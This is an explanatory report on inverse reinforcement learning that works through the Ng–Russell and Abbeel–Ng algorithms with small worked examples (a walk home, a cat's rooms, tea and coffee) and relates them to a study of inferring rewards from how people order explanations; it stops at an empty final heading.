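# Inverse reinforcement learning for recovering a reward function from human-generated explanations

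## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what somebody wants from what they do. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of the situation in which the behaviour occurred. A reward function assigns a number to each action a person or machine might take in each situation, with higher numbers for better choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published some of the first algorithms for it two years later. Engineers have since used IRL to teach a helicopter aerobatics from a pilot's flying and to estimate which roads drivers prefer. In 2020 a group at Arizona State University applied it to people explaining a situation to someone else one fact at a time. The group wanted to recover a reward that measures how hard each fact is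 for the listener to take in.

### A walk home as a decision problem

Most work on IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. This list comes from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and a parallel tradition in economics.

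Suppose a woman walks home from the station every evening. She can take a short route along the high street, which is full of traffic, or a longer, quiet route through the park. On one evening in five, she finds the park gate locked and has to walk round.

| State | Action | Minutes on foot | Minutes beside traffic | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Head for the high street | 2 | 0 | High street |
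| Station | Head for the park | 4 | 0 | Park (0.8) or locked gate (0.2) |
| High street | Walk on | 10 | 10 | Home |
| Park | Walk on | 12 | 0 | Home |
| Locked gate | Walk round | 16 | 10 | Home |

The states are the situations she can be in, and the actions are her options in each. The last column gives the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there.

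The two columns of minutes are reward features, meaning measurable properties of a state or step that the reward function weighs. Say that every minute on foot costs her one point and every minute beside traffic costs a further *c* points:

reward = −(minutes on foot) − *c* × (minutes beside traffic)

The number *c* is a weight that represents how much she minds traffic. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a), where each φ is a reward feature of taking action *a* in state *s* and each *w* is the weight on that feature.

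A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. She has a real choice only at the station, so she has two fixed policies, "park" and "high street", plus any mixture of them, such as tossing a coin. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as "station, head for the park, locked gate, walk round, home". A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or expert produces.

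The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. A reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps ahead counts γ² times as much. The value of a policy is the average discounted total it collects:

V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over all random outcomes, such as the state of the park gate. Setting γ to 0.9 discounts future rewards far too steeply for a quarter-hour walk, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. The results for her two policies are as follows.

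- High street: −2 + 0.9 × (−10 − 10*c*) = −11 − 9*c*
- Park: −4 + 0.9 × [0.8 × (−12) + 0.2 × (−16 − 10*c*)] = −15.52 − 1.8*c*

### The problem forwards and backwards

The forward problem is to find the best behaviour for a given reward. The policy with the highest value is the optimal policy. If the woman doesn't mind traffic (*c* = 0), the high street is better, with a value of −11 against −15.52 for the park. If a minute of traffic bothers her as much as a minute of walking (*c* = 1), the park is better, with −17.32 against −20 for the high street. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for the optimal policy by trial and error, and many of them work even when the program does not know the transition probabilities in advance.

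All of this requires a reward. Chess has a simple one, as Rawat and Rust point out, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that play themselves using this reward have become better than any human. Driving is harder, and Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), use it as their example of a task where it is difficult to specify exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants. Arora and Doshi illustrate the difficulty with a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must also reward it for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and must keep tuning these rewards until the balance looks right. Recordings of people merging onto motorways, however, are easy to obtain.

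The inverse problem starts from such recordings. A neighbour who sees the woman choose the park every evening knows everything in the table except *c*. If she is picking her best policy, then −15.52 − 1.8*c* must be at least −11 − 9*c*, so *c* must be at least about 0.63. The neighbour can therefore infer that she dislikes traffic, and roughly the least she can dislike it. He cannot determine *c* itself, since 0.7 and 7 fit her walks equally well. This is an example of reward ambiguity, which means that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well.

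*Learning agents for uncertain environments* (Russell, 1998) defines the observer's task as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory input, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. In the walking example, the behaviour is the turn she takes at the station, the sensory input is what she can see of where she is, and the model is the table with the reward removed.

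Arora and Doshi's survey defines the problem much as Russell does, but with a weaker goal. Given an MDP without its reward, and either the expert's policy or a set of perfectly observed trajectories, the task is to find the reward that *best explains* the policy or trajectories. They add that this may not be the expert's true reward. The weaker goal is sensible, given how little the neighbour could infer from a whole year of identical walks.

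### Why not just copy the behaviour?

The neighbour could ignore *c* and write down "at the station, head for the park". This is behavioural cloning, which learns a policy directly from demonstrations without inferring a reward. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, chooses a model such as a neural network, and adjusts it until its predicted actions match the expert's. The basic method needs no transition probabilities.

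The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is drift. A cloned policy makes small errors that carry the robot into states the expert never visited. It has no examples there, so it makes larger errors and strays further. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the robot acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state it reached, and the policy is retrained on the answers. Gammelli and colleagues report that this works well across a wide range of tasks, but it requires an expert who is still available.

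The same textbook compares cloning with IRL on the task of crossing a city quickly. A clone of an expert driver learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no example to follow at a junction the expert never used. A learner that infers the reward can pick up a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can also apply in districts the expert never drove through.

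Ng and Russell also argued in 2000, as quoted by Rawat and Rust, that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. A policy has to cover every state, while a reward may need only a few weights. Arora and Doshi report that 24 reward features were enough to describe the helicopter pilot's preferences. Other rewards are far larger. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, on Google Maps, fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. A reward that large is impractical to read for what drivers like, but it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

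A stronger reason to infer the reward is that circumstances change. Suppose the council starts locking the park gate on half of all evenings. Under the cloned rule, the walker still goes to the park. An observer who knows that *c* is 1 can redo the sum, get −21.1 for the park and −20 for the high street, and predict that she will switch. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a policy useless while leaving the reward as useful as before. Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been high for so long that past data contain almost no evidence of the effects of a lower one. The researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other taxes.

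Rawat and Rust also cite a test by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" that could walk normally, and the experimenters then disabled two of its legs. A method that had learned only a policy failed completely, but a new policy trained on the inferred reward found a way to crawl. *f-IRL* (2020) reports the same outcome with a different IRL method and 16 demonstrations, but also reports a failure to match the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported for their method. A second group has therefore reproduced the basic effect, but its exact size is less certain. In both cases the demonstrator was a program already trained to do the task well, which provides much cleaner data than a person does.

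However, finding just any reward that fits is not enough for this. The neighbour knows only that *c* is at least 0.63. With the gate locked half the time, the walker switches to the high street if *c* is below about 1.24 and stays with the park if it is above, so he can't predict what she will do from his year of observations. Fu and colleagues show more generally that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly in one environment and produce the wrong behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

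Finally, the reward may be interesting for its own sake. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) names two uses for the method: acquiring a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. A town planner, for example, might want only to know *c*. This second use depends most on the assumptions. If the woman takes the park because a friend walks a dog there, and no reward feature records the friend, the calculation will wrongly attribute her choice to a strong dislike of traffic. Rawat and Rust report a standing objection to the early methods that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the chosen reward features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

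IRL also takes a lot of computation, because the usual methods solve the forward problem once for each reward they try. Behavioural cloning is probably better for anyone who has plenty of demonstrations and wants the same behaviour in the same environment.

### Two ways an explanation can reveal a reward

People do not only act; they also explain, and an explanation can bear on a reward in two quite different ways.

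An explanation can be a comment on some other task. Suppose the woman tells her neighbour that she would rather walk an extra quarter of an hour than spend ten minutes beside that traffic. Fifteen points of walking are then no worse to her than 10*c* points of traffic, so *c* is at least 1.5. He learns more about *c* from this sentence than from a year of watching her. It also settles the case of the half-locked gate, where she will stay with the park. The inference depends on his believing her, and people exaggerate about traffic. The reward is still the reward for walking home, the states are still places in the town, and the sentence is extra evidence about a weight.

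The behaviour can also be explaining, which is the main subject of this report. An explainer with several facts to convey must choose what order to tell them in. Each choice of what to say next is an action, just like the turn at the station. If explainers consistently prefer some orders to others, an observer can look for a reward under which the preferred orders score highest. That reward describes what the explainers think makes an explanation good.

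*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), the Arizona State work, uses a conversation to illustrate why the order of an explanation matters. Amy suggests a trip to an outlet shop. Monica tells her that the car is ready, which pleases Amy, and that the rain will stop soon, which pleases her more. Monica then mentions that it is a holiday and the shops are closed, and proposes the park instead. Amy is annoyed. Every fact was true and relevant, but if Monica had mentioned the holiday first, the car and the weather would have counted in favour of the park instead of raising Amy's hopes for a trip that could not happen.

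Three facts can be presented in six different orders. The forward problem is to find the best order, given a reward that accounts for the effort of taking in each fact at its place in the sequence. Zakershahrak and colleagues wanted a robot to do this when explaining its plans to a human teammate, but nobody had such a reward, so they worked on the inverse problem. They collected explanations from people, treated each recorded order as a demonstration, and used IRL to look for the reward.

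The case against cloning applies here too. The first task was a scavenger hunt and the second an escape room, and knowing the order in which people prefer to present scavenger-hunt facts does not help with ordering facts about an escape room. A reward can transfer better if some of its features do not depend on the subject matter, such as how much a new fact changes the listener's plan.

The demonstrations come from explainers, though, who may misjudge what listeners find hard to follow, as Monica did. A reward inferred from many explainers will inherit any misjudgements they share. Zakershahrak and colleagues therefore also had to test the resulting explanations on the people receiving them, measuring how well they did the task and how much mental effort it took.

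## Ng and Russell: rewards that make the observed policy optimal

In the walking example, the neighbour could infer only an inequality that *c* must satisfy for the woman's route to be her best one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell address the same problem for a whole MDP in which the observer does not know the reward of any state. They derive a condition that a reward must meet for the observed policy to be optimal, then give a way to choose one reward among the many that meet it.

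In a smaller example, a cat can move between two rooms, the kitchen (state 1) and the sitting room (state 2). Each hour it takes one of two actions. Action a₁ puts it in the sitting room for the next hour, wherever it is now, and action a₂ puts it in the kitchen. The cat always takes a₁. The observer wants to know what reward the cat gets from each room.

### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell make two simplifications. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. The observer numbers the actions separately in each state, so that the observed action is always a₁. If a driver turns left at one junction and right at the next, a₁ means "left" at the first and "right" at the second.

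For each action *a*, a matrix Pₐ holds the transition probabilities. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that *a* leads from state *i* to state *j*. P₁ is the matrix for the observed action. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation in full. It starts from the value V of the observed policy, which is also a list with one entry per state:

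V = R + γP₁V

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it. The agent collects the reward of its current state, plus the discounted average value of wherever a₁ takes it. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.

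A policy is optimal when the agent could not gain in any state by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. Taking action *a* once is worth R + γPₐV. The R is the same whichever action the agent takes, and so is the γ, so both drop out of the comparison. What remains is P₁V ≥ PₐV, and putting in the formula for V gives the condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action *a* other than a₁

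The inequality must hold in every state. R is the unknown reward. The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so each row gives the expected number of visits to every state from one starting state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each starting state. P₁ − Pₐ is the change in next-state probabilities when the agent takes a₁ rather than *a*. The whole product is therefore the value at the next step that the agent would lose by departing from its policy once, and the condition is that this loss is never negative.

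For the cat, P₁ − P₂ has the row (−1, 1) for both rooms, so the condition is that the sitting room's value is at least the kitchen's. From either room the cat will spend the next hour, and every hour after that, in the sitting room. The two values differ only in the first hour's reward, and the condition reduces to

R₂ ≥ R₁

The discount factor has cancelled out. However long the observer watches, he learns only that the cat likes the sitting room at least as much as the kitchen.

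### Rewards that explain any behaviour

R = 0 meets the condition for any policy, because both sides are then zero. So does every constant reward. If each state gives the same reward *k*, then each state has the value *k*/(1 − γ), and no action can lead to a better or worse state. Each row of P₁ and Pₐ sums to 1, so multiplying P₁ − Pₐ by a vector of equal values gives zero. Every action is therefore optimal under a constant reward, including the observed ones.

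Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one doesn't help much, because this rules out a reward of zero everywhere but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the 2000 paper. The cat might prefer the sitting room by a millionth of a point. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves behaviour unchanged, as Martin notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using R and 5R as an example. Later work has formal results on how far this ambiguity extends.

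### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell choose among the remaining rewards with two rules of thumb. A good reward should make the observed action clearly better than the next best one in each state, and its numbers should be small. Combining the two gives this problem:

maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ᵢ − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality condition and |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max in every state

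The first term adds up, over all states *i*, the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best action. The second subtracts the penalty λ‖R‖₁, where λ is a number the observer picks and ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. An L1 penalty tends to make the reward exactly zero in all but a few states. The bound R_max is necessary because multiplying R by ten multiplies the gaps by ten, so without a limit there might be no best answer.

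This is a linear program, meaning a problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Juneja (2020), a student reviewing the paper, couldn't see how a minimum inside a maximum could be linear. We can make the problem linear by adding an unknown for each state and requiring it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps. Maximising the sum then raises each of these unknowns to the smallest gap. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the problem this way so that standard software can solve it. They consider it a real advantage over most later IRL methods, which search for a local optimum and may not settle on one. Reproducible results matter a good deal in psychology or neuroscience, where later experiments may build on the inferred reward.

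The cat's version is small enough to solve by hand. Its gap is R₂ − R₁ in both rooms, so with R_max = 1 the problem is to maximise

2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|)

Three candidate rewards, each written as (kitchen, sitting room), score as follows.

| Reward | Total gap | L1 norm | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

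Each point of reward added to the sitting room, or taken from the kitchen, adds 2 to the objective, minus a penalty of λ. When λ is below 2, moving both rewards to their bounds maximizes the objective, so the solution is (−1, 1). When λ is above 2, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the solution is (0, 0). When λ is exactly 2, all three candidates tie.

The jump is typical. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell describe a "phase transition" at some critical λ, above which the answer is zero and below which it stays well away from zero. They advise choosing λ just below this value, which gives the simplest reward that still distinguishes the observed policy. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a λ at which zero becomes an optimal answer, and for the cat it gives 2. They say that in practice people more often approximate the critical value by repeatedly trying a λ, checking whether the answer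 is zero, and halving the remaining interval.

A cat with no feelings about the kitchen would also spend all day in the sitting room, so the cat's behaviour does not support the dislike of the kitchen that the answer (−1, 1) seems to indicate. Zhu and colleagues allow asymmetric bounds when the observer has prior knowledge, for example that rewards cannot be negative. With the bounds 0 ≤ R ≤ 1, the program returns (0, 1) instead. The observer's choice of bounds therefore determines whether the cat appears to dislike the kitchen or to be indifferent to it.

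### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A list with one reward per state is impossible when the states are, say, all the positions and speeds of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore represents the reward as a weighted sum of reward features, as in the walking example. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum, with the same weights, of the values the policy would have if each feature alone were the reward. Once the observer has calculated those values, every inequality is linear in the weights, so a linear program can still find the weights.

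An infinite state space produces infinitely many inequalities, so the second algorithm checks only a large sample of states. A weighted sum of a few features may also be unable to express any useful reward that meets all the inequalities, so the algorithm allows violations but gives them double weight. If the observed action is better than the best alternative by 3, the score rises by 3, and if it is worse by 3, the score falls by 6.

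The first two algorithms require the expert's complete policy, including what the expert would do in states where nobody has observed them. The third requires only recorded trajectories, which are usually all that is available for people. It assumes that every trajectory starts in the same state, and that the observer can simulate any policy and find an optimal policy for any reward.

1. For each recorded trajectory, add up the discounted total of each reward feature, and average these totals over all the trajectories.
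2. Start with a random policy, simulate it, and average its totals in the same way.
3. Use a linear program to find the weights that put the expert's value as far as possible above the value of every policy tried so far, again with double charges where the expert comes out worse.
4. Find the best policy for those weights, simulate it, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the results are good enough.

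The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes much the same steps. Neither it nor Vaidyanath gives a precise stopping rule, only a large number of rounds or a satisfied observer. Abbeel and Ng later built their method around the averages in step 1.

In the walk home example, step 3 can return a reward under which the woman enjoys every minute on foot. Averaged over many evenings and discounted as before, her trips through the park contain 15.52 minutes on foot and 1.8 minutes beside traffic. Suppose the random policy is the high street, with 11 minutes on foot and 9 beside traffic. This time the neighbour does not fix the weight on walking at −1, but lets both weights range from −1 to 1. The woman's lead over the high street is then 4.52 times the weight on walking minus 7.2 times the weight on traffic, which is largest when the weight on walking is +1 and the weight on traffic is −1.

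The best policy for this reward is to take the park route, which she already does, so the algorithm makes no further corrections. But the neighbour would still be misled by this reward if the council locked the gate more often. He would expect her to keep choosing the park, even if she doesn't mind traffic enough to do so. Maximising the gap between the expert and the alternatives favours rewards that exaggerate their differences, and the longer walk was one of those differences. The neighbour could prevent this particular mistake by requiring the weight on walking to be negative, but only because he already knows something about walkers.

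### The experiments

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on three small problems where they knew the true reward. The programmer Shaz-5 repeated all three experiments and describes the set-ups in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first experiment uses a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where it stops, but each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Only one square carries a reward. Ng and Russell gave their first algorithm the policy and the transition probabilities. The Gradient reports that the estimated reward became simpler as they raised λ. Shaz-5 trained an agent on the grid, applied the algorithm to its policy, and obtained a close approximation to the true reward.

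Zhu and colleagues give figures for the same linear program on a larger, 16-by-16 grid with a 10 per cent chance of a random move. The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.85, where 1 means identical up to scale and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94 per cent of squares. Since the constraints force the observed policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, the other 6 per cent are presumably squares where two actions tie. The calculation took 1.65 seconds.

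The second problem is the mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for every time step until it gets there. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, another programmer's comparison with the original, Ng and Russell modeled the car's movement on a 120 by 120 grid of positions and velocities and checked the inequalities at 5,000 states. Their reward features were 26 evenly spaced bell curves over the car's position. In Shaz-5's account, the fitted reward captures the structure of the true one. The choice of features helped, because none of them involved velocity, so the algorithm could not wrongly reward the car for going fast.

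The third problem is a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves 0.2 units at a time, with some noise, around a 1-by-1 square. The reward is 1 inside a small square in the far corner and 0 elsewhere. The third algorithm, again with bell curves as features, produced what Shaz-5 calls "reasonable solutions".

These tests are favourable because the true rewards are very simple, with one special region and the same value everywhere else, and the L1 penalty steers the first algorithm toward rewards of this kind. The tests are good evidence that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but weak evidence of how well they would work for a person whose preferences are spread over many things.

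### Optimal behaviour and known dynamics

The derivation assumes that the expert acts optimally. If the cat changes rooms every hour, its moves imply that each room is worth at least as much as the other. The two rooms therefore have equal values and equal rewards. Only a constant reward fits, and for any λ above zero the program returns (0, 0). The cat may move because it likes a change of scene, but a reward that depends only on the current room cannot express that preference. Adding "hours spent in this room" to the state would solve the problem, but the observer would have to think of including it.

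Vaidyanath's list of problems that Ng and Russell left for later includes noisy actions, behaviour far from optimal, and fitting different rewards to different regions of the state space. Zhu and colleagues try something similar to the last of these. In their example, the agent chases a single reward that jumps to a random square each time the agent collects it. The agent may cross the same square sometimes heading left and sometimes heading right, so no fixed reward explains the whole chase, and they expect the original program to return zero. They cut the record at each jump and fit a separate reward to each piece. They gave the program the times of the jumps, but an experimenter watching a real animal would have to infer them first. The same difficulty arises with people, who, as Martin notes, solve one problem in several ways and are not always consistent with themselves.

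The other assumption is that the observer knows the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities, including those for actions the expert never takes. The observer needs these because the condition compares where a₁ leads with where its alternatives lead. If someone has shut the kitchen door, both of the cat's actions leave it in the sitting room, P₁ − P₂ is zero, and every reward meets the condition. An observer who thinks the door is open will conclude that the cat prefers the sitting room. Similarly, someone studying explanations needs to know what the listener would have believed if the explainer had told a different fact first. The third algorithm uses a simulator instead of a table of probabilities, but the simulator must also model the door correctly.

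## Abbeel and Ng: matching the expert's feature expectations

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng introduced the term "feature expectations" for the averaged feature totals in Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm. They wanted a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, which is a weaker goal than recovering the reward itself.

### Why the averages are enough

As before, the reward is a weighted sum, now of *k* reward features:

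R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state *s*, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights never change, so they can come outside the average. The remaining average is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations. In the earlier example of the woman who walks home through the park, these are 15.52 minutes on foot and 1.8 minutes beside traffic.

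An apprentice whose feature expectations equal the expert's therefore has the same value as the expert for every possible w. A near match is nearly as good. If the distance between the apprentice's feature expectations μ(π) and the expert's, μ_E, is at most ε, then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line length. The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step uses an assumption that the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, which only fixes the units of reward. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, point out that the distance is exactly the largest possible shortfall over all weights of length 1 or less. Matching the averages therefore protects the apprentice against the worst reward the expert could have.

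Unlike Ng and Russell's condition, this argument does not require the expert to be optimal. A suboptimal expert also has feature expectations, and an apprentice who matches them will perform as poorly as the expert.

### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's main algorithm searches for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. It assumes that the observer knows these expectations and can find the best policy for any given reward.

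1. Pick a random policy, work out its feature expectations, and start a list with it.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that put the expert as far as possible ahead of the best policy on the list. Call this lead *t*.
3. If *t* is at most ε, stop.
4. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Work out that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

This is close to Ng and Russell's procedure for trajectories, but it has a precise stopping rule. It also limits the length of the weight vector w rather than each weight separately, so step 2 needs a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting points into two classes, solves the same problem by finding the widest gap between the classes. Here, one class is the expert and the other is every policy tried so far. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and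 mimicry* accordingly describes the "reward" in step 2 as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from imitators, and step 4 as an attempt to get past that classifier.

When the algorithm stops, no weights of length 1 or less put the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. So whatever the true reward is, at least one policy on the list is almost as good as the expert. The true reward is unknown, so the algorithm can't tell which policy that is. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could watch the policies and pick one. They show that the designer needs to look at no more than *k* + 1 suitably chosen policies, however long the list is.

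The other option is to mix the policies. A mixture draws one policy at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the weighted average of the component policies' feature expectations. A walker who takes the park on three evenings in four and the high street on the fourth averages 14.39 minutes on foot and 3.6 beside traffic. A second quadratic program finds the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's, at a distance of at most ε.

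Switching between whole policies is odd but avoidable. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves that every mixture has an equivalent single policy. In each state, this policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits discounted.

### The projection version

A simpler version needs no quadratic program. It tracks one point, μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture. Each round has the following steps:

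1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, so that the weights point from the current mixture to the expert.
2. Find the best policy for w, and its feature expectations.
3. Move μ̄ along the straight line towards the new policy, stopping at the point nearest the expert.

The rounds end when μ̄ is within ε of the expert's feature expectations. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised this procedure as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function. To speed it up, they used a known variant that can also take "away steps". These steps directly cut the share of unhelpful policies, which early rounds often add and the original method dilutes only slowly. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round, and the variant converged faster on a small grid and in a driving simulator.

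### A perfect imitation with the wrong reward

Suppose a woman drinks tea on 60 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest. Each morning is one trajectory, and the two reward features are "drank tea" and "drank coffee". Her feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4). The policy "always tea" has feature expectations (1, 0), and "always coffee" has (0, 1).

Say the projection version starts with "always tea". Its weights are then

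w = (0.6, 0.4) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.4)

This reward penalises tea and favours coffee, so the best policy for it is "always coffee". The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes straight through the woman's point, and the projection lands on it:

μ̄ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

The distance is now zero, so the algorithm stops after one projection. The apprentice draws "always tea" with probability 0.6 and "always coffee" with probability 0.4, which imitates the woman perfectly.

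The reward, however, is wrong. Under w = (−0.4, 0.4), "always coffee" is worth 0.4 and the woman's own behaviour is worth −0.08, so she is far from optimal under the reward inferred from her. If the algorithm had started with "always coffee", the imitation would have been the same, but the weights would have been (0.6, −0.6), and she would have appeared to dislike coffee rather than tea. Her habits are optimal only if the two weights are equal, in which case every pattern of tea and coffee is optimal.

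Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", and that their guarantees depend only on matching the feature expectations. Gammelli and colleagues present the method as a way to address reward ambiguity, but it does so by making the true reward irrelevant to the apprentice, without resolving the ambiguity. That is good enough for a robot that has to make the drinks, but not for someone who wants to know what the woman likes, which was the Arizona State group's position with its explainers.

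Matching averages can also produce behaviour very different from the expert's. If the only feature is speed, a driver who always drives at 50 has the same average as one who drives at 30 half the days and 70 the rest. Maximum-entropy IRL later added a rule for choosing among behaviours that match the expert's averages.

### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng prove a limit on the number of rounds, which holds for both versions of the algorithm. The distance falls to ε or less after at most

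n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where the O leaves out a constant factor. In the proof, each round multiplies the distance by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²), which is only just below 1. Take 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. No policy can then collect more than 10 points in total, so the apprentice may fall short by a tenth of the maximum. The factor is 0.9995, and the bound in the proof works out at about 6,900 rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30.

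A separate theorem covers the number of demonstrations. In practice the observer has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from *m* recorded trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice falls short of the expert by no more than ε if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof allows ε/2 for the algorithm stopping slightly short of its target and ε/2 for errors in the target. The second error stays below ε/2 if each of the *k* averages is within ε/(2√k) of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray, gives the number of trajectories needed for that.

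With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 2,000 and the logarithm is 5.99, so the theorem requires about 12,000 trajectories. Halving ε would quadruple this. The number of states does not appear in the formula, which Arora and Doshi count as an advantage of the method. The observer only has to estimate ten averages, even though a driver may meet millions of traffic situations.

12,000 trajectories are enough, but usually far more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for trajectories that differ from each other as much as possible. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) prove that the growth with 1/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case for a learner that sees the reward features of the expert's behaviour but not the actions. Even if it knows the transition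 probabilities, such a learner needs on the order of W²/((1−γ)²ε²) observations, where W limits the size of the weights. Their own algorithm needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors. Each observation is a single moment of behaviour rather than a whole trajectory, so this total is not directly comparable with the 12,000. When the learner can also see the actions, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the number needed for behavioural cloning grows only with 1/ε.

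### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares. Each region had one reward feature, which was 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. About nine regions in ten had no reward, and the others had random positive weights. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction, and γ was 0.99. The expert followed the optimal policy.

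The two versions of the algorithm approached the expert's feature expectations at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of trajectories and compared their method with three kinds of copying. One copied the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either to take the expert's most common action there or to choose actions in the same proportions as the expert.

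Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The theorem would require about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the maximum. The rules for whole regions never reached the expert's level because they were too coarse to express the expert's policy. The algorithm needed even fewer trajectories when the experimenters told it which regions had a reward, but not how large the reward was.

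Two details of the comparison favour IRL. The algorithm had an exact solver for the grid and all the transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy on the algorithm's list, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. Even so, the difference is large, and much of it is plausibly because the copying methods had no examples from squares the expert never visited.

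### Five ways to drive

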